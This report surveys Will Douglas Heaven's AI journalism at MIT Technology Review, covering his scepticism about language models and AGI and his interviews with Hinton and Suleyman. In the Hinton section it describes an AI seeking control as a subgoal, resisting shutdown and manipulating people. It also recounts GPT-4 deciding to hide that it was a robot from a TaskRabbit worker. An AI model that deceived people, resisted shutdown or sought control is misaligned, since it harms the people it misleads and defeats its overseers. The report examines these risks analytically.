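# Will Douglas Heaven's AI coverage at MIT Technology Review, 2020 to 2026

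## Who Heaven is and what he covers

Will Douglas Heaven is the senior editor for AI at *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He has written for the magazine since early 2020. He mainly covers the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, the attempt to build AI that matches human abilities, and the researchers who work on both.

### Career

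Heaven earned a doctorate at Imperial College London, in computer science, and also holds a philosophy master's from University College London. SXSW London's *Will Douglas Heaven*, a speaker biography from 2026, credits him with 14 years as a technology journalist, which puts his start at around 2012. His philosophy background shows in several of his longest pieces, which center on what people mean by words such as "intelligence" and "understanding".

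Before joining MIT Technology Review, Heaven was chief technology editor at *New Scientist*, the British science weekly, and founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics. According to his MIT Technology Review author page, *Will Douglas Heaven*, he covers "new research, emerging trends and the people behind them" and knows what it is like to work with robots.

Heaven had joined the magazine by February 2020. On February 6 he published a short article on Facebook's "radioactive data", a way of tracking which images someone has used to train an AI (listed in MIT Technology Review's *ai ethics* topic). The next day he published a piece on software that could fool the AI behind Alexa and Siri by swapping words (listed in its *neural networks* topic). Both were research news and didn't address the larger questions he took up that summer.

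Heaven most likely became senior editor for AI, his present title, in 2020, perhaps on arrival, though this date is harder to establish. Two undated staff lists from Gideon Lichfield's time as editor, MIT Technology Review's *Our Team* and *Our mission*, already name Heaven as senior editor for AI and Karen Hao as senior reporter on the same subject. Lichfield's successor, Mat Honan, was due to start on 17 August 2021, according to *MIT Tech Review hires Honan as editor in chief* (Roush, 2021), so Heaven had the title before then. *Our Team* is probably the older list, because it lacks a post that appears in *Our mission*, editor for a "Pandemic Technology Project".

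When Heaven arrived, Hao was the magazine's better-known AI writer. Her investigation of OpenAI appeared on 17 February 2020, eleven days after his first byline. She also wrote the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, *The Algorithm*, before she left for *The Wall Street Journal* and then *The Atlantic* (Roush, 2023, *Hao joins The Atlantic as contributing writer covering AI*). Heaven wrote a column, also called *The Algorithm*, in the first print issue of 2026.

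An undated copy of Heaven's MIT Technology Review author page shows a total of 165 posts. He is one of several reporters who cover AI for the magazine. The masthead of its January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies*, includes Grace Huckins as a reporter on AI, James O'Donnell on AI and hardware, and Caiwei Chen on China. A subject missing from Heaven's articles may therefore have been covered extensively elsewhere in the magazine.

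### The magazine and its readers

*MIT Technology Review* was founded in 1899 and publishes six print issues a year alongside its website. Its publisher is a nonprofit company wholly owned by MIT, though according to the masthead, the university does not always share the views in its pages. The magazine says its coverage is independent of any influence, "including our ownership by MIT".

In 2025 the magazine had only 54,000 paying subscribers, and MIT paid for another 130,000 copies for its graduates, according to Sciaudone's trade-press profile, *MIT Technology Review's Evolution From Print*. A digital subscription cost $80 a year. The executives Sciaudone interviewed said the readers were technology enthusiasts, senior managers and people who were simply curious, and that many used the coverage to make business and investment decisions. The articles are long, and each goes through three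 rounds of editing.

Sciaudone reported that MIT Technology Review had about $20 million in annual revenue, roughly a third from subscriptions and half from advertising, and that MIT helped to cover the shortfall. Some of the advertising is for AI. The January/February 2026 issue carried an advertisement for Infosys Topaz, a set of AI services for companies, and another for the magazine's own AI conference, with the slogan "Where AI Moves from Pilots to Performance". Heaven also works at the magazine's conferences. His speaker page for its EmTech events lists him for sessions on AI in financial services, fraud and customer experience.

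A sceptic suits this setting. Many of Heaven's readers are deciding whether to buy AI, so they have good reason to pay for warnings about hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence.

Such warnings are also the magazine's policy. In the editor's letter to the same issue, Honan wrote that technology can be a force for good and also "an enormous factory for hype", and said the magazine tries to approach its subjects with "curious skepticism". The issue also has a page called "The AI Hype Index". Some of the scepticism in Heaven's articles therefore comes from the magazine rather than from him alone.

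### What each format reveals of his own opinion

Heaven writes in several formats, some of which reveal more of his own views than others. The January/February 2026 issue includes three of these formats.

One of Heaven's articles is an explainer on how AI generates video, written for people who have never studied the subject. His opinion shows mainly in what he decides needs explaining and in the comparisons he uses.

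Another is *The new biologists*, a reported feature about scientists who study language models as if they were alien organisms. The researchers supply most of the claims, but Heaven decides whom to quote, in what order and with what doubts attached. Those choices frame the story by setting its central question and its assumptions. Readers have to infer his view from that framing, with some caution, because editors also shape the text and commonly write the headline.

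The third is his *Algorithm* column, listed in the table of contents as "On AI boosters who hype first and think later". Columns and signed essays are meant to make arguments, so it is fair to hold Heaven to the judgements he makes in them.

Interviews need more careful reading than any of these. An interview with a frightened scientist is evidence of what the scientist fears. By publishing it at length, Heaven shows that he thinks the fear is worth hearing, but not that he agrees with it.

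The magazine also holds live events called Roundtables, which it describes as half-hour online sessions where subscribers put questions directly to editors. One on 15 September 2026 was about whether AI will really kill us all, and there were more questions than time to answer them. Heaven and Huckins answered the rest in writing. In the Japanese edition of their written answers, MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), the two respond separately to the same question, in the first person. Few other formats present Heaven's opinion so plainly, because a reader who asks "am I going to die?" wants an answer rather than a survey of expert views.

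Outside the magazine, he has been a guest on the American radio programme Science Friday and took part in a panel on the future of AI with Melissa Heikkilä, then the magazine's senior AI reporter. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences announced the panel in *The future of AI*.

### Terms

Five terms come up throughout his work, and people use some of them loosely.

A **large language model** is a neural network that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, often billions. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the values slightly to make the real continuation more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Companies usually train the model further to answer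 questions and follow instructions. To write, the model chooses a likely next word or fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again.

This describes the task the network is trained on but leaves open what it has to learn to do that task well. Much of the argument over whether such systems "understand" anything is about that question.

**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though there is no agreed definition. When Heaven appeared on Science Friday to discuss AGI, the programme introduced it as something that could virtually think on its own or "outperform humans on any task". A summary on Science Friday's page about him describes it as AI that "matches—or outperforms—humans". A system that equals an average office worker at most tasks but loses to specialists at many of them would meet the looser definition and fall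 well short of the stricter one. Two people can therefore expect the same machines and still disagree about whether AGI is close.

**Superintelligence** is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Many researchers treat AGI as the step before it, reasoning that an AI as good as its designers could help design a better one.

**Alignment** is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is difficult because engineers reward behaviour that looks right during training rather than writing out the model's goals, so the model may learn something slightly different from what they intended.

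**Existential risk** is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. In conversation, people often call this "doom" and its probability "p(doom)". "Doomer" is an informal and often unfriendly name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

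The numbers vary accordingly. Axios lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Part of the gap is real disagreement, but part may be because catastrophe includes more outcomes than extinction, a distinction that news stories listing such figures rarely make.

### Main pieces, July 2020 to September 2026

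- **July 2020:** *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, on an early large language model.
- **October 2020:** *Artificial general intelligence: Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?*, a long essay on the history of AGI.
- **November 2020:** *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*, on the AlphaFold system.
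- **July 2021:** *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid. None of them helped*, on medical AI in the pandemic.
- **November 2022:** *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online*, on Galactica, a model for scientific text.
- **February 2023:** *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, a short technical history.
- **March 2023:** *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, from interviews at OpenAI.
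- **May 2023:** *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build*, an interview with a pioneer of neural networks.
- **June 2023:** *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, on the spread of extinction warnings.
- **August 2023:** *Large language models aren't people. Let's stop testing them like they are*, on human exams as tests for AI.
- **October 2023:** *Rogue superintelligence and merging with machines*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.
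- **March 2024:** *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, on gaps in the theory.
- **July 2024:** *What is AI?*, a long essay on the meaning of the term.
- **July 2025:** *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, an interview with Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki.
- **October 2025:** *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay.
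- **December 2025:** *The great AI hype correction of 2025*, an essay on expectations after ChatGPT.
- **January 2026:** *The new biologists*, the feature on scientists who study the insides of language models.
- **September 2026:** *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*, with Grace Huckins.

The last of these came out in the month when a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped bring the debate about AI and extinction to millions of people who had never encountered it, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

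Two themes recur in Heaven's coverage. He argues, mostly in his own voice, that claims about machine minds go beyond the evidence. He says that people who see fluent text assume a mind produced it, and that companies have reasons to encourage this assumption. He also reports, mostly through interviews, that some of the people who know the technology best are afraid of it.

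## The sceptical case: language models and AGI

Heaven's published doubts about language models begin with GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected outside developers in July 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the values set during training), up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 the year before. Early users used it to generate short stories, press releases, guitar tabs and computer code. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, typed in phrases such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got back page layouts.

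In *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, Heaven called the model a big leap forward but denied that it was intelligent. He attributed its output to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". GPT-3 still made ridiculous mistakes that no one with common sense would make, and even its successes read to him like cut-and-paste jobs. He compared it to a vast scrapbook of text snippets from the internet, which it glued together on demand. According to the subtitle, GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence".

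Heaven's claims about GPT-3's mistakes were his best supported. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, by the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, reported tests in which the model showed a poor grasp of reality. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said at the time that the hype was "way too much". Heaven also made some good guesses about how people would use such tools, including better chatbots, coding help, misinformation bots and cheating on homework.

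The scrapbook comparison is less useful. A language model predicts each word from its parameters and keeps no file of snippets to paste from. The comparison has some basis, because models do memorise some passages. But a model that worked like a scrapbook should fail on any problem whose answer it hadn't already stored, and researchers can check this. Heaven admitted in the article that it wasn't clear what went on inside GPT-3.

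### Where he became less sure

Three years later, Heaven still called a language model "a jumped-up autocomplete", but he also reported evidence that was hard to reconcile with that description. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) begins with the psychologist Taylor Webb, who had given GPT-3 abstract problems like those in IQ tests. GPT-3 solved many of them, and Webb said the result "completely upended everything I would have predicted".

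Heaven responded by questioning the tests. A high score is weaker evidence of broad ability in a language model than in a person. Examiners ask a person a few questions and assume that someone who gets them right can do many related things, because in people those abilities usually come together. They may not in a language model, which may also have been trained on similar questions.

The argument is sound, but it helps the sceptic less than it may seem to, because a test designed for people can hide a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them. In *Letter to Editor* (2023), a reply on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the article's message to be that AI is "less human, less capable, and less scary" than many people assert. Only the first claim, that AI is less human, follows from the problem with the tests.

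Some prominent researchers had already changed their minds by then. In Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said language models had challenged her views. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said a model was "much more than a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic parrot" is a common term for a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. He thought the model built some representation of the world, though probably not the way people do.

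By March 2024 Heaven was himself reporting evidence that a language model is more than a scrapbook of memorised examples. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) opens with an accident at OpenAI. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. At first the models memorised the sums they were shown and failed on new ones. Then the researchers left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to a model that could add, even though it had only seen the same sums over and over. Researchers call this sudden success after long failure "grokking".

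Adding is a simple case of generalization, which means handling examples that were not in the training data. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a more striking case to Heaven, in which a model can learn to solve maths problems in English, read some French literature, and then solve maths problems in French.

Textbook statistics suggests that very large models should do badly on new data. Suppose a chart has ten dots scattered around a gentle curve. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and misses most of the dots. A wigglier curve with ten parameters can pass through every dot, but it may swing so far between them that it predicts an eleventh dot badly, which is called overfitting. On the textbook view, as a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises.

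In 2018 the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues found that in certain models the error rises and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. Belkin thinks a bigger model has more possible curves and is more likely to find a smooth one, which tends to predict best. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, and her colleagues called the effect an illusion, arguing that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity and that, with a better measure, large models might behave as textbooks predict after all.

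Heaven didn't take a side. He wrote that models somehow "come up with rules" that they apply to new cases, which is very different from gluing snippets together. He also wrote that nobody knows exactly how or why deep learning, the technique behind these models, works. This acknowledgement is the clearest change in his position, because in 2020 he ruled out "genuine smarts" even though nobody knew then either.

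Later research has not replaced the scrapbook comparison with a simple account of how language models work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have identified some of the procedures that models use to do simple arithmetic or to find a relevant word earlier in a sentence. But a model sometimes uses different procedures for slightly different versions of the same task, for no obvious reason. Some models also contain many separate groups of components that do the same job.

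### From the 2020 AGI essay to the 2025 one

Heaven became more sceptical of AGI even as his view of language models softened. The title of his October 2020 essay on AGI was still a question. AGI was only half respectable then. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told him that talking about it in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", but that the idea was now "coming in from the cold".

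Doubt about AGI was still the norm in 2020. The researcher V. Jagannathan wrote in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* that AGI was "not even close" and that machine intelligence would stay narrow for the foreseeable future. He was responding to an essay, probably Heaven's.

Both of Heaven's essays trace the term to the same few people. In the late 1990s Ben Goertzel founded a startup called Webmind to train what he thought of as a digital baby brain on the early internet. The company soon went bust. Goertzel later needed a title for a book about humanlike AI, and Legg, a former Webmind employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2007, and the next year Goertzel helped set up an annual conference on the subject. Legg took the term with him to DeepMind.

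By the time Heaven (2025) published the second essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the fringe idea was shaping an industry. The essay opens with *Are you feeling it?*, a reference to the "Feel the AGI!" chants that Ilya Sutskever is said to have led at OpenAI. Heaven calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory", but concedes that it isn't exactly one and that the analogy will annoy people.

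He had also shifted his focus from whether the goal made sense, the question in the 2020 title, to why so many people believe in it, the main subject of the 2025 essay. Several of his main sources study belief and society rather than machines. They include Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, and Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University.

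Heaven gives the technical case little space. Goertzel, who expects AGI, tells Heaven he is surprised that some experts think language models could achieve it, but adds that "you can't prove it's not true". Near the end, Heaven sets the technical objections aside in a few words.

Heaven could have made more of the technical arguments against AGI. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes a *New York Times* report in which many scientists said that AGI would need a new idea, beyond networks that find patterns in data. In it, Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that today's technology was "not sufficient to get there". Without that kind of argument, Heaven can explain why people might believe in AGI even if it weren't coming, but he can't show that it isn't.

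### His argument step by step

AGI has no agreed definition. Heaven questions the usual description, a machine that matches humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks, by asking which humans, which tasks and how wide a range. He reports that a Google DeepMind team, including Legg, sorted the existing definitions in 2023. Some required a machine to learn, some to make money, and some to have a body and move about in the world.

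Other evidence supports him. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* compares OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that used a test of $100 billion in profit. On Science Friday in April 2025, Heaven called the money test probably the best definition available, because at least it was precise. But his fellow guest Rumman Chowdhury had just described the same test as $200 billion in revenue.

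People building the technology complain about the term AGI too. Altman has called it a "weakly defined term", according to a 2025 opinion piece in Taipei Times, and "under-defined", according to an interviewer writing for CMSWire. The Taipei Times piece also quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissing the pursuit of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The term AGI is vague, but less follows from that than Heaven suggests. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men plainly are. Likewise, an AI that beat the best experts at virtually every mental task would count as AGI on nearly any definition. Vagueness also undermines the sceptic's own forecasts, because if the term is too vague to predict that AGI will come soon, it is also too vague to predict that it won't. On the radio, Heaven said he didn't think AGI was coming "anytime soon", then immediately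 said he wasn't sure what it would be when it came.

Heaven writes that deadlines for AGI "come and go with a shrug". His example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. It disappointed many enthusiasts, but they pushed back their dates for AGI rather than doubt that it was attainable.

A year later, some prominent forecasts moved the other way, to earlier dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

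Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and these dates have moved in both directions. Heaven's complaint is fairer against people who give a date without a milestone. The AI Futures Project has named a milestone and a year, so readers will be able to tell whether it was wrong.

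Cohen studied People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others kept their belief by concluding that the dead had done something wrong. Cohen sees many parallels with the way people talk about AGI.

Heaven's parallel with the immortality believers in Arizona leaves out AI's partial successes. The Arizona group made no progress towards immortality, whereas AI systems have gained abilities that both sceptics and enthusiasts can test. Heaven acknowledges those results and calls many of them jaw-dropping. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told him that he had it "completely backwards" and that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI won't come. Heaven reports this reply but doesn't say what result would change his own mind, which leaves him open to the charge he makes against believers in AGI.

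Heaven is more convincing about companies' motives. An unnamed senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm, and if it were almost here there would be little point. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, likewise calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*. These motives are a good reason to distrust the dates a company gives for AGI, though they aren't evidence about what its models can do.

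One objection to pursuing AGI is that it diverts money and attention from other work. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, with at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, and two weeks later OpenAI announced another six gigawatts with Nvidia's rival AMD. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care startup Lirio, called the pursuit of something so nebulous "a huge missed opportunity", given the real problems that people already know how to work on. Even Krueger, who expects AGI, agreed that the industry was neglecting areas such as health care.

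The spending is real, but Heaven doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Investors who want a share of a machine that can do any job might not have paid for better diagnostic software. The general models also have practical uses, and Heaven said on the radio that he was "constantly awed" by how good the technology had become.

The claim about attention is harder to judge. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven she worried that lobbying about extinction was drawing attention away from present harms such as inequality. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further, arguing that those who warn most loudly about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. A 2023 remark by Altman, which Heaven quotes, gives this some support. Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that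 AI will kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Even if such warnings have helped the industry, they could still be correct.

### The results of 2026

Three separate claims recur in these articles: that language models can't do certain things, that they don't think, and that AGI is a muddled idea. Recent results are mainly relevant to the first.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. It may have combined existing methods, as human mathematicians also do.

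Chandra and colleagues ran a broader test in physics, *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026). They gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. The graders had at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

GPT-6 Astra comes from the same line of models as GPT-3, so the 2020 subtitle has aged badly if "true intelligence" means the ability to solve hard problems. An editor may have written the subtitle, but the body of the article is Heaven's, and its description of what GPT-3 could do in 2020 is mostly fair. He mistakenly treated the model's weaknesses as evidence of what kind of thing it was, when many of them came from its being an early version.

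The second claim has held up better. Heaven warned in 2020 that people have a low bar for spotting intelligence, and that "if something looks smart, it's easy to kid ourselves that it is". That warning applies better to fluent prose, which can impress a reader without being right, than to a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who is impressed. But a valid proof doesn't show that the system that produced it understands anything the way a mathematician does, still less that it is conscious. Someone who accepts every result of 2026 can still call the systems "mindless" if by "thinking" they mean having an inner life, but not if they mean working through a new problem to a correct answer.

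The sceptic's best reply on AGI is that these successes are lopsided. Proofs and calculations have definite answers, which makes them easier to train on and check than judgements about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. This fits Heaven's remark that intelligence isn't a quantity "you can just ratchet up and up", and that people who are brilliant in one area may be hopeless in another.

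The most careful version of the reply is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. They take a common definition of AGI, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and ask whether humans are truly general. They conclude that AGI, even in its most coherent version, is a flawed way to describe the future of AI, and that AI should specialise instead. Heaven had suggested something similar on the radio, when he asked people to drop the obsession with AGI and look at specific technical advances.

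That is a strong objection to the concept of AGI, but it does little to weaken the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's milestone for 2027 is a specialised system, an AI that can replace the best AI researchers. Such a system could speed up AI development even if it couldn't do everything else a person can and nobody called it AGI.

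## The alarmed case: interviews with Hinton, Sutskever and lab leaders

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines may soon be more intelligent than people, and he isn't sure people would survive that. His fear doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. Heaven visited him at his home in north London four days before news broke that he was leaving Google, and MIT Technology Review published the interview on 2 May 2023. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the interview's central line, "I have suddenly switched my views".

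Hinton was 75 and had spent a decade at Google. He told Heaven that he was getting too old for technical work and wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. He was leaving his job partly so that he could speak about his alarm, so it is unlikely to be explained by what companies may gain when people think their products are powerful enough to be dangerous.

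### Why he thought machines might learn better than brains

Hinton is best known for his work on backpropagation, which he and two colleagues proposed in the 1980s. Almost all neural networks now learn this way. Backpropagation starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in the strength of each connection would affect that error. Training then adjusts each strength in the direction that reduces the error.

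Suppose a network has a single connection of strength 2, which doubles its input. An input of 3 gives 6, but the right answer is 9. If the error is the square of the gap, its slope is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9), or −18, and the minus sign means that a stronger connection would reduce the error. Increasing the strength by a hundredth of 18 raises it to 2.18 and the output to 6.54. Training a large model makes the same kind of adjustment to billions of connections at once.

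For 40 years Hinton regarded neural networks as a poor imitation of the brain, but by 2023 he suspected that they had surpassed it. He told Heaven that the brain has 100 trillion connections and language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. By those figures, GPT-4 held more than 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a human brain, and Hinton concluded that it might have a better learning algorithm than ours.

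These figures are rough. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton put the figure at a thousand times later that week, rather than hundreds. There is no agreed way to count what a person knows, and much of the brain is used for seeing and moving rather than storing facts. GPT-4 had also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a network can hold than of how well it learns from a given amount of experience.

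Hinton responded to the common complaint that networks learn slowly by saying that, after its main training, a model can learn a new task from a few examples, about as fast as a person can. Adults also bring years of earlier learning to a new task, which makes the comparison fairer, but the model needed much more text than a person does to reach that point.

Heaven also asked about language models making things up. Hinton replied that "people always confabulate", meaning that they fill gaps in their memory with plausible inventions, though he admitted that people usually get things more or less right. His reply weakens part of Heaven's 2020 case, which treated GPT-3's silly mistakes as evidence that it wasn't intelligent. If intelligent people make things up too, then a model can do so and still be intelligent.

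Hinton also argued that networks can share what they learn more directly than people can. Engineers can run many copies of a model, give each copy different material, and combine their adjustments so that every copy benefits from all of it. This works because the copies have identical connections. People's brains are wired differently, so one person can't copy another's connection strengths and has to learn through speech, writing or demonstration. "It's as if there were 10,000 of us," Hinton said, and as soon as one learned something, all of them knew it.

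Hinton later told RNZ (2024) that he recognized this advantage at the beginning of 2023, while trying to make AI more energy-efficient. The argument about sharing is the stronger of the two because it is based on how digital computers work rather than on a guess about how much GPT-4 knows. But his word "instantly" exaggerates how the sharing happens in ordinary use. During training, companies usually combine what the copies learn, but a chatbot's connections normally stay fixed while people talk to it.

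### How it could go wrong

Heaven put the danger of deliberate misuse first. Hinton expected "bad actors", among whom he named Vladimir Putin and Ron DeSantis, to use AI to win wars or manipulate voters. He said Putin wouldn't hesitate to build highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and that anyone who wanted such robots to be good at it would give them the freedom to plan how to do it.

Planning means forming subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. Someone told to organise a conference will first try to get a room and a budget. Some subgoals, such as having more money, help with almost any goal. Hinton's example from biology was getting more energy, and he imagined robots deciding to "reroute all the electricity to my chips". Making more copies of themselves would also be useful.

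Hinton put the point more generally on 3 May, when Heaven interviewed him on stage at EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference. He said a system able to create subgoals would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with reaching almost any other goal. A system with an ordinary goal could resist people who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't finish the job once it was off, even if it didn't hate people or want power for its own sake.

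The gap in this step, the most important in the alarmed case, is that control could be useful to a system without the system seeking it regardless of the consequences. Someone who needs money doesn't usually rob a bank, because other goals and the risk of punishment rule it out. Hinton's conclusion holds only if a system can plan well, has real means to act, and lacks a reliable equivalent of those restraints. Engineers' attempt to supply them is the problem of alignment, which Hinton said on stage "seems very hard to me".

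An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes a small real case in which researchers had GPT-4 recruit a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the researchers prompted the model for its reasoning, it replied, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and added that it should make up an excuse. Wright treats the deception as a subgoal that the model formed by itself. The model acted dishonestly in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal, though this is still a long way from seeking control.

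Hinton also said on stage that a machine might not need robots or weapons. It could be very good at manipulating people into acting for it, having read every novel and "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He said a skilled manipulator can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself".

Heaven wrote in his 2023 article that Hinton was especially worried about people misusing AI, and readers could easily have come away thinking that Putin was the main problem. In a later interview with Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton called misuse more urgent, but said that people hadn't understood the risk that AI smarter than us "may just take over", and that he had wanted to warn them about it.

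### The replies, and Heaven's verdict

Heaven quotes the two people who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. One of them, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that machines would become smarter than people in every area. But he expected "a new renaissance for humanity", and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter. He pointed to politics and business, where he said the smartest people are not the most dominating.

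LeCun's reply answers the claim that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but not the argument about subgoals, in which a system seeks control because control is useful. His examples also come from within one species, where the differences in intelligence are fairly small.

Yoshua Bengio was less sure. He told Heaven he had seen no solid argument ruling out risks of the size Hinton described, but warned that too much fear can be paralysing. He also doubted that laws and treaties, which take years, could keep up with a technology that advances sharply every few months.

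Hinton hoped that technology leaders would agree on the risks, and he offered the international ban on chemical weapons as a possible model. But he wasn't confident. He had recently watched *Don't Look Up*, a film in which everyone dies because people can't agree on what to do about an approaching comet. "I think it's like that with AI," he said.

At the conference he also said he thought it naive to expect anyone to stop developing AI, because companies and countries compete and the technology has real benefits in fields such as medicine. Those benefits also weaken the comparison with chemical weapons, which few people would miss. His one hopeful point was that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, so they all have a reason to cooperate to prevent it. He also said it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

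At the end of the article, Heaven says he shares Hinton's "bleak assessment" of people's ability to act together against serious threats. He says AI could do real harm by upending jobs and worsening inequality, sexism and racism. But he doesn't go as far as Hinton, writing, "I still can't make the jump from large language models to robot overlords." He adds that perhaps he is an optimist.

Heaven's verdict is honest, but he doesn't say which step he rejects. He might doubt that language models will become much smarter, that they will form dangerous subgoals, or that people would fail to stop them. Each doubt would need different evidence. The phrase "robot overlords" also makes the claim sound sillier than it was, because a system that manipulates people doesn't need robots.

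The remark about optimism refers to Hinton's earlier comment in the interview that people's views of superintelligence depend on their temperament. Hinton called himself "mildly depressed" and said that mildly depressed people usually judge risks correctly.

### Suleyman's next product

In September 2023 Heaven interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted to build the kind of software that worried Hinton. Thubron's *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI* summarises how Suleyman divided recent AI into waves. Systems in the first wave classified images and sounds, and those in the second generated new material. The next wave would be "interactive AI", which carries out tasks in several steps by calling on other software and on people.

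Hinton feared that such systems would choose harmful steps, whereas Suleyman looked forward to the tasks they could finish. Suleyman did call for robust regulation, but he didn't think it would be hard to achieve. In his introduction, which appears in OODA Loop's *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023), Heaven notes that Suleyman had a new billion-dollar company, Inflection, and one of the world's biggest stocks of specialised AI hardware. This helps readers weigh Suleyman's prediction that the kind of product he was building would come next.

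### Sutskever and the superintelligence that doesn't exist yet

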